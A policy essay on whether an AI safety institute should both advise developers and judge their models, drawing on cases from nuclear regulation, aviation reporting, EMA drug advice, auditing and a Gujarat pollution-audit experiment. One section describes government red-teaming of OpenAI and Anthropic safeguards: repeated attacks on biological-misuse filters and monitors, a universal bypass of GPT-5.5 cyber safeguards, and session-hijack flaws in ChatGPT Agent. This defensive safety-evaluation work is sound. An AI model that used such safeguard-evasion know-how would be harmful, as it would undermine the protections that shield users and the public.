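Suppose an adviser would catch 90% of a model's faults and a separate judge would catch 80%. If bias leads the adviser to drop fewer than one in nine of its findings, it is still the better judge. If the separate judge could catch only 60%, the adviser could drop a third of its findings and still do as well. The case for separation is therefore weaker where an outsider would struggle to understand the model, and stronger where standard tests reveal most faults.

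In this calculation, bias raises the share of findings that the adviser drops, while developers' silence lowers the share of problems it detects. If developers became so guarded with an adviser who could punish them that the adviser detected only 80% of problems, it would lose its advantage over a separate judge, and dropping even one finding in a hundred would make it the worse judge.

Passing information between the bodies could help more than either arrangement in the table. If the adviser gave its notes to a separate judge, who caught 90% and dropped nothing, only 20 unsafe models would pass, making up 2.6% of all models that passed. This assumes that written notes can include everything the adviser learned, and that developers would speak as freely if they knew the judge would see the notes.

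The table also leaves out how advice can make models safer before they are judged. Suppose advice cuts the number of unsafe models from 200 to 100. Even if the adviser then judges with the same bias, 4.5% of the models it passes are unsafe, slightly fewer than with a separate judge and no advice. If a separate adviser gives the same help and a separate judge catches 80% of the remaining unsafe models, the figure falls to 2.3%. In this example, separation works best when someone funds both the adviser and the judge. A government that separates the roles only by forbidding its testers to advise could end up with more unsafe models on the market than before.

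### Proposals in Britain

The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want to keep developers' cooperation and back it with law. In *Guardrails for growth*, they wrote that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation and access to talent, which they want to protect and strengthen, have made its work possible. But the gaps they list include the lack of any statutory power to see models and of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and they suggest that Britain may need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

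The committee also wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept and which safeguards it needs. Its summary lists the missing powers but doesn't name the body that should hold them. If AISI held them, the cooperation that the committee values might become more guarded. A new regulator would depend on AISI, or on experts like AISI's, to tell it when to use them.

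A second parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has asked more directly for a regulator. In its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. That single body would do a great deal of judging, but it would not have to help developers with their safeguards, so it could exist alongside an AISI that kept to advice and research.

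An earlier government plan came close to that division. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reported in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* that ministers intended to consult on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. They also intended to give AISI a basis in statute to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. This would have given AISI legal permanence without making it the body that developers had to obey. The Tony Blair Institute had warned that such plans can lapse, as happened with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body that was supposed to become independent but never did.

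By December 2026 the government was resisting even a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected calls for one and warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone. This extends the worry about silence, since a company might withhold its whole product rather than a few awkward facts. Separating AISI from the regulator would not remove that risk, because the company would be reacting to the law, whoever enforced it.

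Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest relying less on the state as judge. AISI would help set requirements for private testing firms, particularly those that check AI used in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met these requirements, and those firms would assess the models. AISI would mainly advise the testers, so its advice would be a step removed from any developer's design.

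Cavanaugh and Camilleri also hope that Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, will become the standard tool for public bodies, private testers and developers. That would lower costs for new firms. But a developer's adviser and its judge might then run the same tests and miss the same problems, which would limit the benefit of keeping them separate.

### Three agencies that lost a role

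People who favour separation often point to American agencies that once had to help an industry grow while keeping it safe.

The Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged nuclear power and licensed reactors. Its reputation suffered in the early 1970s, when public hearings revealed that some of its experts doubted its standards for emergency cooling. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. But after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old habit of promoting the industry still influenced the new regulator.

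Until 1996, the law told the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as make it safe. This dual role drew criticism after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida that May, killing all 110 people on board. In October, Congress rewrote the agency's duties to put more weight on safety, but it has never split the agency. The same people went on doing much the same work, and the law still tells the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

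The Minerals Management Service sold offshore drilling rights, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The next month the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety enforcement and revenue. A presidential commission later concluded that revenue had come ahead of safety. It also found that inspectors had lacked training and resources, which reorganising the agency could not provide.

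All three reforms separated regulation from promotion, but promotion is slightly different from advice. An agency that promotes an industry wants the whole industry to prosper, and may be lenient with a reactor it has never worked on. An adviser has a stake in one design. It can want that design to pass without caring about the industry's profits, and it may well advise spending more on safety.

Congress never gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a duty to promote nuclear power, but the commission publishes guidance on how to comply with its rules and meets companies before they apply for a licence. The 1974 reform that created it removed the conflict of interest between promoting the industry and regulating it, but left the new regulator free to tell applicants what it would accept.

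The closest parallel in Britain is AISI's place in the Cabinet Office, which also promotes AI in the public sector. In the session that Byrne transcribed, Burnham said one of his principles was that the government should always be thinking about how to "maximise the benefit while closing down the risks". That aim is reasonable for a prime minister, who has to weigh both, but it is close to the pair of duties that Congress took away from the Atomic Energy Commission. A government that followed the American precedents would move AISI away from the officials who promote AI, but could let it keep advising developers.

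## Whether advising gives the judge information it could not otherwise get

An adviser's bias may be worth accepting if advising teaches the evaluator things that an inspector would miss. A developer might tell an adviser about a flaw it would have hidden from an inspector, or the developer and adviser might together find a flaw that neither knew about. Whether a developer discloses a flaw depends mostly on what it expects to happen afterward, while finding new flaws together depends more on time, skill and access.

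### When a developer will admit to a flaw

Suppose a developer knows of a flaw in a safeguard that nobody outside the company has noticed. If it tells the evaluator, it has to repair the flaw, which costs £2 million, and there is a chance *u* that somebody uses the admission against it, which costs another £10 million. If it keeps quiet, it avoids the cost of the repair, but there is a chance *c* that someone finds the flaw and it pays a £20 million penalty. On average, in millions of pounds, disclosing costs 2 + 10*u* and concealing costs 20*c*. A developer that cares only about money will choose whichever is cheaper.

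| Situation | *u* | *c* | Cost of disclosing | Cost of concealing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little trust, weak inspection | 50% | 30% | 7 | 6 | Conceal |
| High trust, weak inspection | 10% | 30% | 3 | 6 | Disclose |
| Little trust, strong inspection | 50% | 50% | 7 | 10 | Disclose |

Trust and inspection powers can therefore substitute for each other. A rise of five percentage points in *c* offsets a rise of ten points in *u*. A developer would confess even to an evaluator that was certain to impose a penalty of 12, if the chance of discovery were above 60%.

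Trust in the adviser does less to encourage disclosure when the repair is expensive. If fixing the flaw means postponing a launch, the repair might cost 8 instead of 2. With a 30% chance of discovery, the developer would then keep quiet even if it were certain the adviser would never pass anything on. AISI's lack of powers therefore doesn't guarantee that developers will be candid in the weeks before a release, when delay costs the most.

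The calculation leaves out the option of repairing the flaw and telling nobody. A developer that can do this alone loses only 2. The public gets a safer model, but the evaluator learns nothing about the kind of mistake the company makes. A developer has more reason to talk if it needs help, for example from government specialists who can check whether the repair works. If that help is worth 3 to the developer, its loss from disclosing in the first row of the table falls from 7 to 4, and it discloses even though it has little trust in the evaluator. This counts in favour of combining the roles, because a judge who only punishes can offer no such help.

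### Why pilots report to NASA

In 1976, NASA took over collecting pilots' safety reports from the FAA, which moved American aviation from the first row of the table to the second. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

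The FAA's reporting scheme, which began the following May, was meant to spread such warnings. It already promised leniency to most people who reported, so the main change under NASA was in who saw their names. This made a report less likely to hurt its author, but did not change the chance that an inspector would discover the mistake.

That chance was low, because many cockpit errors leave no trace and only the crew know about them. The FAA could not have made up for pilots' distrust by inspecting more. An AI regulator is in a better position, since its staff can attack a model thousands of times and do not have to be present when something goes wrong.

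Pilots also have a reason to report mistakes that someone else may have noticed. If they report to NASA within ten days, the FAA's waiver usually applies even if the FAA later learns of the violation from another source. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with a recent violation on their record. NASA has received more than two million reports.

An enforcer can also receive admissions directly, as the FAA has done since the 1990s. Under its Aviation Safety Action Programs, a pilot's report goes to a committee with members from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA agrees not to punish the pilot. Many American airlines now have such a program. Pilots confide in these committees because the FAA has limited its own power to punish them in advance and because their union is represented. So aviation's history supports limits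 on how a regulator may use an admission, but a separate agency is only one way to impose them.

NASA's scheme removes names from reports, so the FAA can learn that a chart confuses pilots but not which pilot misread it. That is enough to correct the chart. But an official deciding whether a company may release a model needs to know about that particular model, so anonymous reports from across the industry would be of little use.

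### Scientific advice on medicines

Drug companies do share confidential information about particular products with the regulator that will judge them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for sale throughout the EU and advises companies on how to test them. The same committee formally adopts the advice and later recommends whether to approve the medicine.

A company that wants advice sends the EMA its plan, a list of questions and its proposed answers. Two members of a working party each lead a team that reports on the plan. The working party may then consult other committees, outside experts and patients, and may invite the company to a meeting, especially if it disagrees with the plan. The procedure takes at most 70 days, according to *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews* (Regnström, 2017).

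The EMA's *Scientific advice and protocol assistance* says a company can ask whether a planned trial will last long enough or compare the medicine with the right alternative, but not whether the results of a finished trial are good enough for approval. The advice does not bind either side. But *European Medicines Agency Guidance for Applicants seeking scientific advice and protocol assistance* (2025) says that assessors will consider how closely a company followed the advice, and that the company must justify any departure from it.

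The EMA started 792 of these procedures in 2025, up from 582 in 2016 (Gravanis 2025, *Updates from EMA on scientific advice*), but meetings have become rarer. In 2018 the working party held an average of 21 meetings a month, compared with 58 first reports on companies' plans. By 2025 it was holding 7 meetings a month, compared with 68 reports. Most of the advice is now given in writing, so an engineer has few chances to make an offhand remark like the one that revealed the weak filter in the pathogen case.

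Advising lets the EMA see plans that may never lead to an application. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* followed 59 medicines whose developers had sought advice on trials that could change course as results came in. The researchers traced what became of the trials through the EMA's records, a commercial database and public registries. A regulator that saw only finished applications would not have known about some of those plans.

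A company that wants approval, though, has to submit its results whether or not it took advice. The main benefit of early contact is that the company runs the right trial, because a regulator can only demand data that exists. The AI equivalent would be agreeing before training on which records a developer should keep, or which unprotected versions of the model it should save for testers.

Gravanis, Berntgen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and ongoing initiatives towards better integrated EU scientific advice*, add that detailed knowledge of a product is scientifically relevant to its later assessment. They work for the EMA and national regulators, so they know the process well but are describing their own system. They accept that different people should lead the advice and the assessment where possible, as the European Ombudsman had recommended after an inquiry.

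### Does the advice work?

Two analyses by EMA staff compare companies that followed the agency's advice with those that did not. The first, published by Regnström and colleagues in 2010 and summarised in Regnström's slides, covers 188 applications decided between 2004 and 2007. *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency* (Hofer and colleagues, 2015) covers 232 applications from 2008 to 2012. In both, companies counted as following the advice if their main trials complied with it on the outcome measured, the comparison treatment and the statistical methods. The approval rates below for the earlier period are back-calculated from the published odds ratios.

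| Advice on the main trials | Approved, 2004–2007 | Approved, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 of 129 (72%) | 62 of 89 (70%) |
| Received and followed | 38 of 39 (97%) | 74 of 88 (84%) |
| Received but not followed | 6 of 20 (30%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

Another 25 applications in the later period had received advice, but the researchers could not tell whether the companies had followed it.

Asking for advice made little difference by itself. In the later period, 74% of applications with advice succeeded, compared with 70% of those without. Companies that followed the advice did much better than companies that ignored it, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain, particularly in the earlier analysis, where only one application that had followed the advice failed. In that analysis, the odds of approval for companies that followed the advice were 38 to 1, about 14.7 times the odds for companies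 with no advice, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 2 to 111.

The gap could have three explanations. The advice may have led to better trials, better companies may have been more likely to follow it, or the EMA may have been more lenient toward trials it had helped design. Only the first explanation would clearly support giving advice, and the third would count against letting the adviser judge.

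The best evidence that advice improves trials comes from companies that changed their plans. Hofer and colleagues found that the EMA considered only 39 of 118 plans acceptable when companies first submitted them for advice. Of the other 79 companies, 50 changed their plans as the EMA advised, and 86% of those won approval, about the same as the 84% of companies whose plans were acceptable from the start and stayed that way. Only 41% of the 29 companies that did not make the changes won approval.

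Even so, the companies that made the changes may have been better at developing drugs in general. In the 2010 analysis, large companies followed the advice 84% of the time and small ones only 25%. Suppose the advice had no effect, and large companies won approval 90% of the time and small ones 50%. With 100 applications from each group, 81% of those that followed the advice would succeed, against 57% of the rest, a gap of 24 percentage points due entirely to company size. The analysis did adjust for size, and compliance still predicted approval, but size is a rough measure of a company's competence.

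Hofer and colleagues' figures are some evidence that competence did matter. Companies that ignored the advice averaged 9.6 major objections during the assessment, compared with 5.2 for those that followed it. More than half of that difference came from objections about manufacturing quality and pre-clinical tests, which the researchers had not used to measure compliance. Companies that rejected advice about their trials also seem to have done worse work in those areas, and advice about trial statistics can hardly explain that.

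Leniency is harder to detect. If contact with a company were enough to soften the EMA, companies that received advice should have done much better overall, and they did not. But an adviser can also be biased toward its own suggestions, favouring companies that followed them and being harsh on those that refused. Schoorman found this pattern among supervisors whose views on a hiring had been overruled. This bias would also produce the results in the table, where companies that ignored the advice did far worse than those that never asked. The innocent explanation is that the EMA correctly told those companies their trials were weak.

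To separate these explanations, an early EMA analysis of 148 applications adjusted for company size and for a score of the clinical evidence from 0 to 10. If better trials fully explained the link between compliance and approval, adjusting for a good measure of the evidence should have removed most of it. After these adjustments, the odds of approval were still 9.6 times as high for companies that had followed advice as for all the others. Leniency could explain some of that difference, but the score may have been crude, and the confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 78.3. The analysts also described the work as unfinished.

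The 2010 analysis also classified compliance after the EMA had decided on the applications. People who know that an application failed may be quicker to notice where it departed from the advice. A stronger study would have people classify the applications without knowing the result, then compare the approved medicines over time. If the EMA had been too lenient toward its own advice, medicines whose developers followed it should have had more safety problems after approval than other approved medicines.

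Recent studies do little to settle the question, because so many companies now take advice. *Trends in oncology marketing applications in the European Union* (2026) covers 60 applications for cancer medicines between January 2020 and January 2025. Of the 60, 55 had received advice and only one was ultimately refused, after two other companies successfully challenged their refusals. The study excluded withdrawn applications, so it may have missed some failures. Reviews were generally shorter after advice, but the comparison group had only five applications, so the difference may be due to chance. The study also came from a consultancy that helps companies deal with regulators.

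Companies that skip advice may need it less. In *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs*, 78 applicants had taken advice and 18 had not. Most of the medicines from those 18 belonged to an established class, so their developers could see what the EMA had required of similar products. If companies seek advice mainly for harder cases, it may improve their chances of approval even though approval rates are similar with and without it.

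Some critics object to private advice whatever its effect on approval rates. *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018), an editorial in the independent drug journal *Prescrire International*, argues that a regulator should set standards in detailed public guidelines, which would treat every company alike and let outsiders check the standards. But guidelines take time to write and cannot cover a new kind of medicine in advance. The EMA partly meets the objection by including a summary of its advice in its public report after approval, though it keeps the advice confidential during development.

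### What joint testing found in AI

AI evaluators have less experience of advising and no comparable statistics. The best evidence comes from the developers and institutes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work with AISI and the US centre, then called CAISI.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The centre's staff found two new security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless, but found otherwise after further work. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Early access had helped the staff understand the product's design, although they carried out the attacks after its release.

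AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI let AISI test unfinished safeguards, models with some protections removed and systems with particular defences switched off. AISI could also read OpenAI's internal rules and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watched for misuse. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led OpenAI to change its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters.

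Anthropic described a similar arrangement in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It gave both organizations early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models, along with documents on how the filters worked and their known weaknesses. Testers could also see the filters' scores during an attack. One attack exposed a problem so general that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single fault. The teams were in contact every day at critical times.

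The institutes agree that the work helped. NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US centre, said the centre's research had led to concrete security improvements at both companies. Feedback was part of the American plan from the start: NIST announced in 2024 that the centre would suggest safety improvements to both companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that the work should inform governments about AI's risks as well as help developers, and that it benefited from non-public tools and details.

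All these accounts come from organisations with a reason to present the work as a success. The companies chose which faults to describe, and outsiders cannot tell whether they held back others. OpenAI also reported AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but AISI had helped to strengthen them, so its judgement carries a self-review threat. AISI did have specific grounds for its view. By the end, an attack that worked across many harmful requests took sophisticated methods to develop and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

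AISI is still tough on companies it works with. In spring 2026 it found a general way around the safeguards against malicious hacking on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the method worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. The safeguards' failure is strong evidence of a weakness, but a pass would have been less convincing because OpenAI had chosen the requests.

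### Whether compulsory access would have found the same

Government staff found most of these flaws themselves, as with the weaknesses that Narayan described. The companies disclosed information that made the search easier, including Anthropic's list of known weaknesses. A regulator could have demanded much of this by law, including a company's internal rules, the designs of its safeguards and versions of the model with fewer protections. With the same material and equally skilled staff, it would probably have found many of the same flaws.

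A law would have more trouble getting companies to make repairs as quickly. A test lasting ten working days allows about ten rounds of attack and repair if the company makes its repairs overnight, but only three if each round takes three days, and a company could work at the slower pace without breaking any law. OpenAI also built special versions of its systems in response to AISI's results. A regulator can order technical help, but it may struggle to prove that an engineer could have been more helpful.

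Forcing companies to hand over their lists of known weaknesses could also make those lists less complete, because lawyers who expect a regulator to demand them may advise staff to write less down. The regulator could require companies to keep such lists, but it would then have to know what a complete one looks like.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from finding faults and testing the repairs, which requires little advice. An evaluator that reports a fault and leaves the company to fix it is involved at the lowest level. Anthropic's account also describes some fuller advice, on what evidence the company needed and how it should monitor its models after release. But an evaluator that stuck to reporting faults could learn most of what AISI learned without judging its own designs.

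An evaluator that also advises the developer would still need attacks the developer had not seen, because a developer can fix the faults listed in a report without making the safeguard stronger overall. The AI Security Institute already takes a similar precaution when it measures what a model can do, using one set of tasks to find the best prompts and another for the final score. An evaluator could devise new attacks after the last repair, then report any that worked so the developer could fix those faults too.

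Voluntary access can also stop altogether. On 9 September 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without giving it to AISI. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. The gap followed a request from the White House and access resumed after 17 days, so the companies had not necessarily lost trust in AISI. But during the gap, AISI could not use good relations with their engineers to learn about a model it had never seen.

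A legal right to test models would protect AISI against some of these gaps, and a waiver like the FAA's could protect companies that promptly report their own faults. In the disclosure example, if the two together cut the chance that an admission hurts the company to 10% and raised the chance of discovery to 50%, disclosing would cost the company 3 and concealing would cost it 10. Even if the repair delayed a launch and cost 8, disclosing would cost 9, which is still less than concealing.

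## Whether paid advice softens an auditor's verdict

A private evaluator that sells advice to a developer has two reasons to soften its verdict. It may be judging a design it helped shape, and it could lose its fee, because a developer that dislikes the report can hire a rival next time. Accounting firms have long faced this financial pressure. Companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts, and for decades many also bought tax advice, computer systems and management consulting from them. Most of the research on paid advice therefore comes from accounting, and much of the law followed a single scandal.

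### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, was worth almost $80 billion at its peak in August 2000. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Clikeman writes in *Enron* that the company was Andersen's second-largest client, and that in 2000 Andersen's Houston office billed it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

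Andersen advised Enron on some of the deals that led to Enron's collapse. Enron used a group of partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. The 2002 Powers report, from an inquiry by Enron's board, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on these partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees. Andersen then approved accounts that treated the partnerships as separate from Enron. In October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, and by December it was bankrupt. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

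Andersen's staff met in February 2001 and discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest. They also estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and concluded that they could manage the risks, according to documents that Fox News (2015) described. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later denied that such sums had made the firm less vigilant. "That's a lot of money, we understand that," he said on television, as the magazine CFO reported.

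We can't tell from the case which payments mattered. Even if Andersen had sold Enron no consulting, it would still have risked $25 million a year in audit fees by rejecting the accounts. The $100 million was a forecast, so Andersen may have cared more about future fees than current ones. Andersen also faced a self-review threat because it had advised on the partnerships and could not have objected to the accounts without questioning its own work.

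### Bans and caps

The U.S. Congress responded with section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids an accounting firm to sell certain services to a company while auditing it. The firm may not keep the company's books, design its financial computer systems, value its assets, do its actuarial work or run its internal audit. It also may not act as the company's manager, recruiter, broker, investment adviser or lawyer, or provide expert services unrelated to the audit. A new oversight board can add to the list or grant exemptions case by case. Other services, including tax advice, generally need advance approval from the company's audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit), and the company must tell its investors about the approval.

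Many of the banned services produce something that the auditor would later have to check, such as a factory valuation that appears in the client's accounts. For an AI evaluator, the equivalents would be designing a developer's filters, writing its safety argument or running its internal red team. The ban covers only a firm's own audit clients, so the firm can sell the same services to anyone else.

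The European Union went further in Regulation 537/2014, which covers listed companies, banks and insurers. It also bans payroll services and most tax advice, though member states may allow some tax and valuation work that has no material effect on the accounts. Once an auditor has sold permitted services for three years in a row, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If Enron's audit fee for 2000 had been typical, a 70% cap would have limited Andersen's other fees to $17.5 million, compared with the $27 million it billed.

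A cap alone would not have stopped Andersen from advising on the partnerships, because its $5.7 million fee for that advice was well below the $17.5 million cap. Caps reduce self-interest by limiting how much the auditor has to lose, but they do little about self-review, which depends on what the advice was about. Banning particular services deals with self-review better, but leaves the auditor dependent on the audit fee. The EU therefore also requires auditors who receive more than 15% of their total fees from one client for three years running to discuss the threat to their independence with the client's audit committee. The committee then has to consider asking another firm to review the audit. If the dependence continues, it can keep the auditor for at most two more years.

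The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set a more specific rule for credit rating agencies, banning them from rating products whose structure they had recommended. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies to grade them. An agency might tell a bank to set aside a larger reserve against unpaid mortgages, then give the improved security its top grade. The SEC said the agencies were "in effect, rating their own work", according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq (2009). It imposed the ban because it decided that nobody could manage the conflict effectively.

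The SEC was less strict about credit rating agencies taking money from clients they rate than about agencies rating work they helped create. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an agency may sell other services to a client it rates if it discloses the conflict and has written procedures for managing it. But it may not issue a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year.

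Rating agencies may still give feedback during the rating process, and the SEC admitted that feedback could be hard to distinguish from a recommendation. In the pathogen case, telling the developer that six of 200 attacks got through would be feedback, and proposing a second filter would be a recommendation. A similar rule for AI would stop evaluators from judging their own designs. But a bank could resubmit a security until it got the grade it wanted, and a developer could adjust a filter until it passed, without the evaluator recommending anything.

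### What the studies of fees found

Since 2001, American companies have had to disclose what they pay their auditors for the audit and for other services. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson, 2002) used 3,074 of the first disclosures to study whether these fees were linked to signs that managers had adjusted their profits. One sign is a profit that only just beats stock market analysts' forecasts. Another is unusually large accruals, the parts of profit that rest on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, rather than on cash. Both signs were more common where other services made up a larger share of the auditor's fees.

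Part of that result did not hold up when Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew allowed for each company's performance in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003), using a sample of about the same size. Performance matters because growing or struggling companies can have unusual accruals for innocent reasons and may also need more consulting. With this adjustment, the link with accruals that raised profits disappeared. A link remained with accruals that lowered profits, but a company trying to make its results look better would have little reason to use those.

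An auditor's decisions are a more direct test than a client's profits. If a company may not survive the next year, its auditor should say so in a going-concern opinion. Clients dread these warnings because they can frighten off lenders, so a lenient auditor would tend to leave them out. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam examined 1,158 companies in financial distress, 96 of which received such a warning for the first time. They found no significant sign that auditors who were paid more for consulting gave fewer warnings. In their view, auditors feared lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than losing a client.

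In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz asked whether Congress had banned the right services. When a company has to correct accounts it has already published, its auditor has usually missed something, so the researchers compared the auditor fees of companies that corrected their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with those of similar companies that did not. Fees for designing financial computer systems and for internal audit, both of which Congress had banned, had no significant link with corrections. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax services, which Congress still allowed, made fewer corrections. Only fees for a miscellaneous group of other services had some link with more corrections.

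*Auditor Independence and Audit Quality* (Nopmanee Tepalagul and Ling Lin, 2015) reviews research published in nine leading journals between 1976 and 2013. Most of the studies did not find that selling clients other services made audits worse. There was more evidence that it made audits look worse to investors, which would matter to an AI evaluator whose main product is public trust.

Later work suggests that selling other services can also weaken audits by distracting auditors, even when they don't favour a client. In *The Distraction Effect of Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (2021), Erik Beardsley, Andrew Imdieke and Thomas Omer found that audits were worse at offices that concentrated on selling other services, even for clients that bought none. An evaluator whose best staff spend most of their time on consulting could have the same problem.

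### Knowledge spillover

Advice might also improve an audit, because consultants learn things about a company that its auditors can use. Accountants call this knowledge spillover. For instance, someone who prepares a company's tax return may find a subsidiary that the accounts leave out. Spillover could explain why companies that bought tax services from their auditor made fewer corrections, but well-run companies may also have been more likely to buy them.

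*Non-Audit Services and Knowledge Spillovers* (2012), by Robert Knechel, Divesh Sharma and Vineeta Sharma, found that auditors in New Zealand who sold a client more non-audit services finished its audit sooner. This is consistent with auditors using what they learned about the business from the other work, but also with their having become less careful.

Spillover and bias can cancel each other out. An auditor who finds more errors because of the consulting but overlooks some to keep that work may report no more than before. A researcher comparing fees with reported errors would then find no effect. Investors might not mind, because only the reported errors matter to them. But the balance could easily differ in AI, where an adviser may learn far more about the product than a tax consultant learns about a company's accounts, and may also help to design what it later judges.

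### Why fees are a weak measure

A finding of no link is also weak evidence when the outcome is rare. Suppose the 1,158 distressed companies were split into two equal groups, one with high consulting fees and one with low. If fees made no difference, each group would have about 48 of the 96 warnings, but chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 57 to 39 about one time in twenty. A study of this size could therefore miss a bias that suppressed a quarter of the warnings. DeFond and colleagues used a more refined method, but they had the same 96 warnings.

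Fees are also a poor measure of what an individual auditor stands to lose. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived without it. But the career of the partner in charge of the audit depended on Enron.

A measure of current fees also leaves out the fees an auditor hopes to earn later. In *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (2014), Monika Causholli, Dennis Chambers and Jeff Payne found signs of weaker audits before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at companies that bought much more from their auditors the following year. An auditor hoping to win consulting work may be as reluctant to offend a client as one who already has it, but a researcher would count that auditor's consulting fees as low in the year of the audit.

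How closely outsiders watch the auditor may matter more than the fee. For *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (2015), Timothy Bell, Causholli and Knechel obtained one large accounting firm's internal reviews of its own audits. Higher fees for non-audit services were associated with better audits of listed companies but worse audits of private ones. Listed companies have public investors who may sue, and government-backed inspectors check their audits. This scrutiny may explain the difference if it limits the bias from the fees while the auditor keeps the knowledge gained from the other work.

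### The Gujarat experiment

None of these researchers could decide which companies bought advice or check the accounts themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had similar control in their study of pollution audits, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They changed auditors' incentives at random in the Indian state of Gujarat and sent engineers to find out what the auditors should have reported.

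Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, recommends ways to control them, and reports to the state's pollution board. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their measurements.

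The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. At 240 of the plants the old system continued. At the other 233, the researchers changed it in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. These back-checks typically came about ten days after the auditor's visit.
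- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The gap was widest for fine particles in the air: the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Many false readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show that a plant complied but not so low as to look suspicious.

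| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

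About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The size of the difference is uncertain, since a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

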